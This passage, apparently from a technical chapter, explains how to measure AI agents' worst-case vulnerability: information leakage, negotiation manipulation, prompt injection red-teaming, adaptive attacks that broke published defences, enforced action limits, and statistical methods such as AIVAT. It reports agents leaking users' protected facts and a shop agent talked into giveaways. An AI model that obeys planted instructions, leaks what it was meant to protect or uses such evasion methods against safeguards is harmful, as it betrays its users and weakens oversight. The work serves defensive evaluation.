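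In a leak case, the agent has a task, some facts it may share and some it should protect. An opponent model sees only the conversation and tries to work out the protected facts. A judge model then scores from 0 to 1 how much of each fact the opponent recovered. Leakage is the average of these scores, weighted from 1 to 3 by how sensitive each fact is. Suppose a tenant's agent is protecting a maximum rent (weight 3), a moving deadline (weight 2) and a dislike of the current flat (weight 1). If the opponent recovers the rent completely, a third of the deadline and nothing else, leakage is (3 + 0.66) / 6, or 61%. The judge also scores progress on the task, because an agent could avoid every leak by saying nothing.

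In a manipulation case, the agent chooses between options after reading genuine evidence and manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements or false urgency. Its decision counts as correct if it is the best choice given only the genuine evidence. A judge also checks whether that evidence supports the agent's stated reasons.

| Agent | Task progress | Leakage | Correct decisions | Reasons supported |
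|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.8% | 11.3% | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 19.3% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 37.0% | 58.6% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 62.8% | 5.6% | 71.3% | 98.6% |
| Marin 8B | 51.5% | 56.6% | 51.6% | 46.3% |
| Marin 8B, trained | 62.5% | 13.0% | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.5% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 59.5% | 19.0% | 65.7% | 90.6% |

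GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. A prompt about loyalty lowered its leakage to 16.3% but raised Opus 4.8's slightly, to 12.5%. Training the small models against an opponent worked much better. Llama then leaked less than either commercial model, though it still made more wrong decisions. When the trained models leaked, they typically added an unrequested supporting fact to a legitimate request. They scored higher on supported reasons partly because they gave fewer reasons.

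Huang and colleagues used the same opponent model in training and testing, so the trained models' leakage could have been low because they had adapted to that opponent. To check this, they switched the opponent to Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama kept 82.5% of its improvement and Qwen kept 86.5%.

Neither opponent learns from experience, however, so the leakage figures don't measure the worst case. Huang and colleagues ran the opponent at four temperatures and averaged the results, but the four runs together recovered 26% to 39% more facts than any single run. A real opponent can reread the same message repeatedly, so the pooled figure is closer to what it could learn, though it would also make more wrong guesses. An opponent that learned which questions to ask might recover even more.

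### Doing worse than players who ignore the secret

In a few games, a tester can find a serious weakness without building a strong opponent, by comparing the target with a very simple strategy. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) makes this comparison using the party game The Chameleon. In the paper's version, four players see a list of 16 words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which one is the secret word. Each player in turn says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote is wrong, or if it is caught but guesses the secret word.

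The three informed players need to say words that show one another they know the secret without giving it away. But they could instead ignore the secret, say something meaningless and always vote for the first player. The chameleon goes first a quarter of the time and, because it has no clues to the secret, guesses wrong 15 times in 16. The informed players therefore win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%, of games, whatever the chameleon does.

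Three copies of GPT-5 playing against a GPT-5 chameleon won none of 100 games. They identified the chameleon in 64 games but still lost, because it guessed the secret word each time. When other models played against copies of themselves, the informed players won between 2% (GPT-4.1) and 11% (Qwen3 32B) of games. A GPT-4.1 chameleon could guess the secret word about 85% of the time from the first informed player's word alone.

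The 23% strategy assumes the players agreed beforehand whom to vote for. The models had no chance to do so, but random voting would work too. If every player votes at random for one of the others, each is equally likely to get the most votes, so the vote still finds the chameleon a quarter of the time. All three informed players would have to choose meaningless words independently, which three copies of the same model could plausibly do.

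The comparison shows that the GPT-5 team's exploitability is at least about 23 percentage points. Making the comparison takes no training and very few games, but it works only where the tester can calculate what a simple strategy guarantees. In most negotiations, the only such guarantee is a payoff of zero from walking away.

Telling the models to be cryptic hardly helped. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's win rate against a copy of itself from 6% to 7%. Karabag and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity to make its words less revealing, which raised the rate to 11%. The same adjustment raised Qwen3's win rate from 11% to 18%, still below 23%.

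### A shop with mischievous customers

People can invent attacks no test designer thought of. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as the shop's chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

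The staff moved on to other tricks. One employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent then announced that a human employee had won the job. As of December 2025, the shop did well with honest customers but was still vulnerable to dishonest ones.

Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain part of the drop in discounts. The company eventually handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. In a field trial like this, the attackers' effort changes from week to week and nobody records it, so fewer losses could mean a stronger agent or less effort from attackers. The trial is much better at showing that a weakness exists than at measuring whether it has gone away.

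### Telling manipulation from poor bargaining

An agent can get a bad deal even when nobody manipulates it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Agents running on Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less than agents on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent. People with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage, so complaints are not a reliable sign of exploitation. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

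Some agents have habits that are easy to exploit without saying anything clever. In some conditions of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal they received 100% of the time, so a seller could profit just by answering faster than its rivals. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), raising a camera's opening price from $520 to $550 raised the average price that Gemini 1.5 Pro paid from $432 to $445. In another exchange from that paper, GPT-4o mini offered $480, then $475, then $450, then $480 again.

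To measure the effect of deception, a tester has to run the same negotiation with and without it. Oh and colleagues compared an ordinary single-product market with one where either side could misrepresent the facts. Four of the five buyers scored slightly higher in the deceptive market, though most of the differences were within the spread of the results. Allowing sellers to lie apparently didn't make them more dangerous to these buyers, which were rather old models. The buyers could lie too, which may have helped them.

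Losses from deception are easier to calculate when each deceptive sale costs the buyer a known amount. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) uses GPT-4o to simulate a market in which honest trade benefits both sides, whether the product is good or bad. A buyer who pays the good-product price for a bad product loses $4, so the buyers' direct loss from deception is $4 times the number of such sales.

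Manipulation spread over many conversations is harder to count. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) placed small language model agents in a simulated New York, where other agents tried to steer them past billboards. The travellers rejected more than 90% of individual suggestions to go to a billboard, but even after the best round of training, 70.7% of the travellers visited one. Small failure rates add up, since an agent that gives in to one suggestion in ten has about a 72% chance of giving in at least once in 12 suggestions. But some travellers may have passed a billboard without being steered there, and the three language models that judged the records agreed only weakly on how far each traveller had been manipulated.

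The format that Liu, Chen and colleagues used keeps talk separate from formal offers, so a tester can use it to find out why the purchasing agent with the secret $500 limit overpays. Suppose that, with an ordinary seller, a skilled buyer pays $370 on average and the agent pays $400. The $30 difference comes from poor bargaining. Suppose also that a seller trained against the agent gets $450. The tester then lets the trained seller choose its offers as before, but has software replace its talk with a plain statement of the price. If the agent now pays $430, then $30 of the extra $50 came from the seller's offers and $20 from what it said. A developer could recover the $20 by teaching the agent to doubt unsupported claims, but an agent that doubts every claim would still pay $430.

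## Red-teaming agents that use tools

The opponents in those negotiation tests could influence an agent only through what they said and offered. An agent that uses tools also reads emails, web pages and files, and then sends messages, changes data or spends money. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Testers look for this weakness by *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf.

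Red-teaming is a search for a best response in which the opponent's moves are pieces of text. The attacker's payoff is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected payoff of planting a text d is

p(d) = the probability that the agent carries out the attacker's task after reading d

The worst case is the largest p(d) over every text the attacker could plant, and the best attack a tester finds gives only a lower bound on it. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, though some papers instead report the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked.

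### A protocol for the search

Suppose the purchasing agent with the $500 limit also reads product pages and email. A tester could proceed in this order:

1. State the user's task and the attacker's goal. The user might want a printer, while the attacker wants the agent to send the user's order history to an outside address.
2. List the channels the attacker controls. A seller can write its own product page but not the user's instructions. Other possible channels include the agent's long-term memory, the descriptions of its tools and messages from other agents, according to Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.
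3. Decide what the attacker knows, including whether it has read how the defence works.
4. Set the budget, including the number of attempts per task and whether the agent's memory is wiped between them.
5. Say how the attacker improves. It might replay a fixed list, rewrite its text after each failure, or train a model to write better texts.
6. Define success by what the agent did. Ordinary software can check whether the order history left the outbox.
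7. Measure how well the agent does its normal job, both with and without an attack.

The first step should include asking the agent directly to do what the attacker wants, to check whether it can. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on simulated office tasks. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. But the model could achieve only three of the attacker's six goals when asked directly, so part of its apparent security came from its inability to do the tasks.

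The last step matters because an agent that never opens email is immune to instructions hidden in email. In *PIPETTE*, a filter called PromptGuard cut the success rate of one fixed attack on Qwen3 4B from 46% to 0.24%. But the filter also removed material the agent needed, so the agent completed the user's task in only 16% of attacked cases, compared with 32% with no defence.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

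Like a fixed poker opponent, a static attack is limited because nobody designed it to beat the particular target being tested. Static attacks are also limited because developers have often seen the standard ones before they build a defence, and may even train on them.

An early study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defences on agents built from two small models. Attackers with full access to the model and the defence adapted their attacks, and succeeded more than half the time in every case. Without any defence, only 9% of the ordinary attacks had succeeded against one of the agents, so a static test would have made it look fairly safe. A filter that caught 61% of the ordinary attacks caught between 1% and 10% of the adaptive ones.

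*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) did the same to twelve published defences, most of whose papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
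| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on earlier attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters out attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
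| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, chat and travel bookings. Its static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Most of the automated attackers were language models that proposed a text, read the target's response and tried again. In one version, a second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 so the attacker could learn from its failures, as the Go attackers did. But attackers can game detailed scores. One learned to raise its score without doing anything a real attacker would want, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the successes by hand.

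The table doesn't rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and chose the attack they expected to work best in each case. They also deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. Their results show that these defences can be broken but give little information about how much effort it takes. A filter that makes an attack take two days instead of ten minutes still stops many casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful as one layer of protection.

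### What human attackers add

The same study included a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of cases that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

This comparison somewhat favours the people. Hundreds of contestants produce more varied attacks than one search program, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which a real attacker usually can't. But their job was harder in that they didn't know whether a defence was in place, and an attempt scored points only if the agent also finished its user's task.

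The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These counts don't reliably show which defence is weaker, because the prizes rewarded short attacks and people kept submitting after they had won.

Human attackers can also try attacks that an automated attacker refuses to write because of its safety training. But they are expensive, and no one can repeat their work under identical conditions on a later model. It makes sense to run the automated search first and then pay people to attack whatever it fails to break. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling these people exactly how the defence works. Testers should also record how many hours the attackers spend. Anthropic now includes outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty in its tests of prompt injection.

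### Learning from failed attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from its own failures. Three models attacked and defended in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered everything it had tried, while the defender started afresh each time.

| Defender | Attacker succeeded on the first attempt | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
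|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Extra attempts would help even an attacker that learned nothing. To separate learning from luck, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory in three scenarios but still allowed it 15 attempts. An attacker with memory won 13 of 36 contests, and an attacker without it won none.

Memory helped the defender too. In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender forgot each attempt and in 17 of 54 when it remembered them. Wiping an agent's memory simplifies testing but may make the agent easier to attack. Testers should therefore give the agent the same kind of memory it has in actual use.

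The study also helps explain why static tests give such low attack success rates. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 12% against the other two. Static benchmarks usually consist of attacks developed against other models, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacks don't transfer well.

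Average success rates also hid large differences between scenarios. When Jain and colleagues ran more contests in two scenarios, Opus revealed a protected secret in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3 of 60. False claims of authority worked against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and against Opus in none. Adding a paragraph to the prompt about which information to trust stopped every false-authority attack but had no effect on the leaks. A real attacker can choose the goal most likely to succeed against the target, so the success rate in the worst scenario is more informative than the average.

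These were simplified agents. They read the task and wrote an answer, and software checked the answer, but no tool ever ran.

### Training an agent on the attacks it lost to

Developers often train an agent on the attacks that their red team discovers. *PIPETTE* found that a more successful red team often doesn't produce a safer agent. Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each searched for attacks on Qwen3 4B in 560 training tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer in 33%.

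The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the agent on each collection of attacks. They tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The highest success rate was 47.5% against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations of model and training method, probably because PISmith kept rewording a few tricks, so the agent trained on thousands of examples of the same weakness.

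*PIPETTE*'s own attacker earns extra reward for a successful attack that doesn't resemble its earlier ones. The defender trains on the results and is rewarded both for finishing the user's task and for ignoring the attack. The table shows how often the stronger of two automated searches succeeded on the 40 test tasks after this training.

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | *PIPETTE* |
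|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Not tested | 10.0% |

The agents also kept nearly all their ability to do ordinary work. After the training, Qwen3.6 completed 92.8% of tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 93.8% before.

The two searches tested only one of the two kinds of adaptive attacker that *PIPETTE* distinguishes. The paper assumes an attacker that knows how the defence works and also improves by querying the target repeatedly, but the searches relied on repeated queries alone. They ran up to about 250 attempts per task, using standard instructions that contained nothing specific to *PIPETTE*, and the model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters. Against another defence, MELON, knowing how the defence worked raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%, so a stronger attacker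 that had read the *PIPETTE* paper might do considerably better than these figures suggest.

### Figures from the laboratories

AI developers publish a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. Many cards now cover prompt injection, but they report different measurements. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks the results down by type of task, number of attempts and use of safeguards. VentureBeat found no comparable breakdown in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3.

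The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give results from the Claude Opus 5 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes the GPT-5.6 card as updated in August 2026.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
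| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with planted instructions | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

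In OpenAI's tests, 3.77% of individual attack attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In Gray Swan's tests, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. Comparing OpenAI's 3.77% with Gray Swan's 2.0% would make the two models look close, although they differ by a factor of ten on the same test.

The Space Lab describes the Gray Swan benchmark as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which suggests a fixed collection. If so, the 15 attempts are drawn from existing attacks, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 itself might succeed more often. Jain and colleagues found that attacks transfer unevenly between models, so a model's score may also depend on which models the attacks were first written for.

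A success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is stated. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, an average of 1.4 per environment. The attacker may have succeeded once or twice in every environment or many times in just a few. The second outcome would be much better for users, because all 100 attempts would have failed in most environments.

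Safeguards greatly reduce the attack success rate in these tests. In a browser test of Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when one safeguard scanned what the model read for planted instructions and another reviewed risky actions before they ran. Buyers need to know whether a published figure covers the model alone or the whole product.

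Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but that in some cases it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

### Exploitation or a change of game

Suppose one seller persuades the purchasing agent to pay $450 for a printer worth $370. Another hides an instruction in its product page that gets the agent to send that seller the user's order history. The first seller has clearly exploited the agent's bargaining strategy, but it is less clear whether the second has exploited a strategy or started a different game.

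One can argue that the hidden instruction makes this a different game from bargaining. It has nothing to do with the price of a printer, and better bargaining wouldn't have helped, just as better betting doesn't stop a poker player from stealing chips. The remedy is to control what the agent is allowed to do, which is a job for security engineers.

An agent's strategy specifies what it does after every possible history, including histories that contain planted text. If a seller can put text on its page, planting instructions is one of its available moves, whatever the designer intended. A casino enforces the rules of poker, but nobody makes sellers put only product descriptions on their pages.

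The second argument seems stronger for agents in actual use, but a tester doesn't have to settle the matter. The two tests differ in their opponent class. A bargaining test allows only opponents that make offers and talk, while an injection test also allows opponents that write to the agent's other inputs. Each test measures a worst case over the opponents it allows, so an agent may do well on one and badly on the other.

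Some cases fall between security failure and deception. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an agent decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. Such replies are a normal part of peer review, and the attacker wins by lying in one. Jain and colleagues count this as a security failure, but it would probably count as deception in a negotiation benchmark. The same mistake could therefore count towards different scores in two benchmarks.

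To compare an attack success rate with a loss in dollars or poker chips, a tester also has to estimate the damage from each success. If 2% of dishonest product pages trigger an unwanted $500 purchase, the average loss is $10 per dishonest page. That is less than the $80 lost to the persuasive seller, though most people would find the unwanted purchase more alarming. If each success instead exposes a company's customer records, the same 2% could be intolerable. The average loss across all pages also depends on how many are dishonest, which red-teaming can't measure.

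### Limits enforced outside the model

All the tests so far put a floor under the worst case. A ceiling is harder to get, because someone would have to show that no text whatever makes the agent misbehave. But if ordinary software controls what the agent can do, there is no need to examine every text. Let H be the greatest harm that any permitted sequence of actions can cause. Then

harm(π, d) ≤ H for every agent π and every planted text d

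For example, suppose a payment service lets the purchasing agent make one purchase a day, of at most $500, and ships only to the user's address. A successful injection can then waste at most $500 a day through purchases. This limit holds even if the attack works every time or the developer replaces the model with a worse one.

Databases had a similar problem when attackers slipped commands into web forms. Filters for malicious commands kept failing. The lasting fix was to set the structure of a database command before inserting any outside text, so that the database could treat the text only as data. Narisetty and colleagues point out that language models can't use this fix directly, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so the separation has to happen where the agent acts.

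The ceiling on losses holds only if every action passes through the check, the attacker can't alter the check, and the check is simple enough to verify. Computer security engineers have used these requirements since the 1970s. A second language model that judges whether an action looks safe is too complex to meet the last requirement. It may still block most attacks, as the safeguards on Opus 5 did, but it can't guarantee a maximum loss.

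Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a list of rules. They ran it three times on AgentDojo with the small Qwen model.

| Condition | Attack success | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, in sharp contrast to the results of Nasr and colleagues. But the attacker used one handwritten template with no automated search. Narisetty and colleagues think disguising the attack from Progent may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. They work for a company building this kind of security tool, and they acknowledge that a single weak attack can prove little.

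Progent in this configuration also doesn't guarantee an upper limit, because a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task after reading new material. The adaptive attack targeted this part of the system. A developer who wants a guaranteed limit has to fix at least some rules in advance.

Progent's limits reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by about two-fifths and required about 15 times as many model calls. CaMeL, another system of this type, has one model write a plan from the user's request alone, while a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted material. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its developers report no successful injections of the kind it was built to stop. *PIPETTE* tested CaMeL with two smaller models and found that static attacks succeeded 1% to 3% of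 the time.

In some tasks, an agent's actions are hard to limit because outside text has to determine them. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar, the sender inevitably influences the calendar. Asking the user to approve each action helps at first, but people who see many requests start to approve them without reading them. Even when actions are limited, false statements in a summary can still mislead the person who reads it.

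Fixed limits have an advantage against slow attacks. Planted text can enter an agent's memory and take effect weeks later, and Chu found no benchmark for this among the 116 papers surveyed. A $500 cap on each payment works the same way however long ago the agent read the text, but it still lets the agent pay $450 for a $370 printer.

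## Estimating and reporting the worst case

A $500 cap limits how much an agent can spend, but it doesn't show how well the agent bargains below the cap. The main evidence on that is how much money attackers have taken from it. Attack results are noisy, and several common mistakes make them too high or too low.

### Why attacks give a lower bound

Any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so the tester should report the result of the strongest attack found. If five dishonest sellers overcharge the purchasing agent by $5, $8, $0, $30 and $12 on average, the tester should report $30. The mean across the five, $11, mostly reflects how many weak sellers the tester included.

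The attacks should also be of different kinds. Local best response and approximate best response each missed losses that the other found, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked safe against weaker attacks.

A measured loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but only up to sampling error. Suppose the tester holds 400 conversations with the strongest seller and 400 with an ordinary one. The agent pays the strongest seller $30 more on average, and prices have a standard deviation of $60 in each group. The standard error of the difference is about $4.24. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from $30 gives $23, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the strongest seller takes at least $23 more on average than the ordinary one.

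### Choosing and scoring on the same data

That calculation assumes the tester chose the strongest seller before holding the 800 conversations. If the tester used the same conversations to pick the strongest seller, the result is biased upward.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a target plays uniformly at random, so its exploitability is zero, and a tester watches 30 throws that happen to include 13 rocks, 9 papers and 8 scissors. Always playing paper would have won 13 rounds and lost 8, for an average gain of 5/30, or about 0.17, per round. The tester might conclude that the target plays too much rock.

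Some move nearly always looks profitable in this way. In each round, a fixed move earns 1, 0 or −1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 2/3. Over n rounds, its average gain therefore has a standard deviation of √(2/3n), or 0.149 when n is 30. The gains of the three possible moves always add up to zero, so the largest can't be negative. When n is fairly large, it averages about 1.04 standard deviations:

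average apparent exploitability ≈ 1.04 × √(2/3n) ≈ 0.85/√n

With 30 throws, this bias is about 0.15 points a round, more than half the true exploitability of the rock-heavy player described earlier. It falls to 0.05 with 300 throws and 0.015 with 3,000.

Giving the opponent more ways to respond increases the bias. If the opponent can choose a different reply after each of the target's previous moves, the tester must base each choice on only about ten throws, and the random player's apparent exploitability rises to about 0.27. Testing 12 prompt wordings with 30 throws each doesn't reduce the bias, because choosing a separate best response for each wording adds a bias of 0.15 to each estimate.

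The solution is to score the response on *held-out data*, which played no part in choosing it. The tester could use the first 15 throws to choose a move and score it on the other 15. Against the random player, any move earns zero on average in the second half, so the bias disappears. Foster split the replies to each prompt in the same way.

Held-out scores tend to be too low when the target is exploitable. The rock-heavy player's true exploitability is 0.25. Choosing a move and scoring it on the same 30 throws gives an average estimate of about 0.27, while choosing on 15 and scoring on the other 15 gives about 0.17, because a tester with only 15 throws to choose from picks the wrong move about 27% of the time. An estimate that tends to be low is still valid as a lower bound, and more data brings it closer to the true value. The tester can also swap the two halves and average the results,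 which uses every throw.

The same bias affects the choice among trained opponents. Suppose ten trained sellers are equally good, and the average price each one gets has a standard error of $3. The seller with the highest average will appear about $4.60 better than it is. The tester therefore needs separate conversations for training the sellers, choosing one and scoring it.

### Reducing the effect of luck

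In poker, luck can hide even a large difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin, yet the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

*Duplicate dealing*, the seat-swapping method that Game Arena used, removes some of the luck because each player also gets the other's hands. Some luck remained in Game Arena because the models acted differently when they played the same cards from the other seat, and drew different conclusions about each other.

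The models could see earlier hands, so results within each 100-hand sequence were also related. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole sequences, not single hands. The same approach applies to a ten-round negotiation, where counting each round as a separate observation can make the margin of error up to about three times too small.

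A negotiation test can apply the idea of duplicate dealing by giving every seller the same products and the same secret limits. A seller then can't score well just because it met buyers with more money.

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", removes much more luck. It needs the exact action probabilities of at least one player and rough estimates of how much each card or action is worth. At every random event with known probabilities, it replaces the estimated value of what happened with the average estimated value of everything that could have happened, weighted by probability.

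For example, suppose an attacking program bets a weak hand a quarter of the time and otherwise checks. The estimated values are +2 big blinds for betting and −2 for checking, so the average before the choice is −1. If the program bets, AIVAT subtracts 3 from its result, and if it checks, AIVAT adds 1. These corrections average ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 1 = 0. They would average zero even with poor estimates, so AIVAT doesn't bias the score, but better estimates remove more luck. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the known player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

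Over a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 13.0 to 4.0 big blinds per hand. Because the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, a margin of error of ±5 big blinds per 100 hands would require about 259,000 hands without AIVAT and about 25,000 with it.

Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 on 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Without AIVAT, the same precision would have cost about $19,000.

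AIVAT needs only one player's strategy, so testers can use it to measure exploitability without knowing the language model's probabilities if the attacker is a program whose probabilities they can read. If the attacker also reasons in text before acting, AIVAT can correct only for the luck of the cards. In Burch and colleagues' test, that correction cut the standard deviation by just 18%, which would reduce the number of hands needed by about a third.

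The tester must fix the value estimates before looking at the results, because tuning them on those results can bias the scores. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands from an earlier match between the program Pluribus and human professionals, and tuned the estimates to make the scores on those same hands vary as little as possible. Every player then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the estimates differently, they could make the same player look like a clear winner or a clear loser. This is selection bias again, which scoring new hands would reveal.

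### Deciding when to stop

Checking the results after every game and stopping once they look convincing can produce many false findings. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated 2,000 players whose true average was zero. They checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onward, for up to 5,000 hands, and stopped when it excluded zero. This produced a false finding for 61% of the players.

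The simplest solution is to fix the number of games in advance. The alternative is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals wide enough that the chance of any of them ever excluding the true value is at most 5%. The tester can then stop at any time.

Li and colleagues combined confidence sequences with AIVAT and applied them to 71,439 hands played by 15 language model agents. AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. With an approximate confidence sequence, estimates without AIVAT needed a median of 74 times as many hands to reach a margin of ±1 big blind per hand.

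That saving is impressive, but ±1 big blind a hand is ±100 per 100 hands, about six times GPT-5.3's loss to GTO Wizard AI. The approximate version also gave false findings for 10.4% of the simulated players, about twice the intended rate. It did detect real differences fairly quickly, finding a true average of 10 big blinds per 100 hands within 5,000 hands for 81% of the players.

An exact version keeps the error rate at 5%, but its margin depends on the largest result a hand could produce. With stacks of 200 big blinds, a margin of ±5 big blinds per 100 hands would take at least 59,000 hands, however much luck AIVAT removes. That would cost roughly $4,000 to $18,000 at the $0.07 to $0.30 a hand that Li and colleagues report for language model agents. The guarantee also requires a proven limit on the corrected results, which Li and colleagues have for Leduc but not for full hold'em.

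### Repeated attempts

Sometimes an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the second figure in examining a published comparison of two attacks. The comparison reported 89% success for an attack that had 392 attempts at each request, and 31% for one that had a single attempt.

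Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeating harmful requests without any trick. At a high temperature, Llama 2 7B, an old model, complied with 83% of the requests at least once in 50 attempts. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success. A tester who reports success over many attempts should therefore include plain repetition as a baseline.

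The formula can fail badly when tasks differ in difficulty. In each case below, the average success rate per attempt is 1%.

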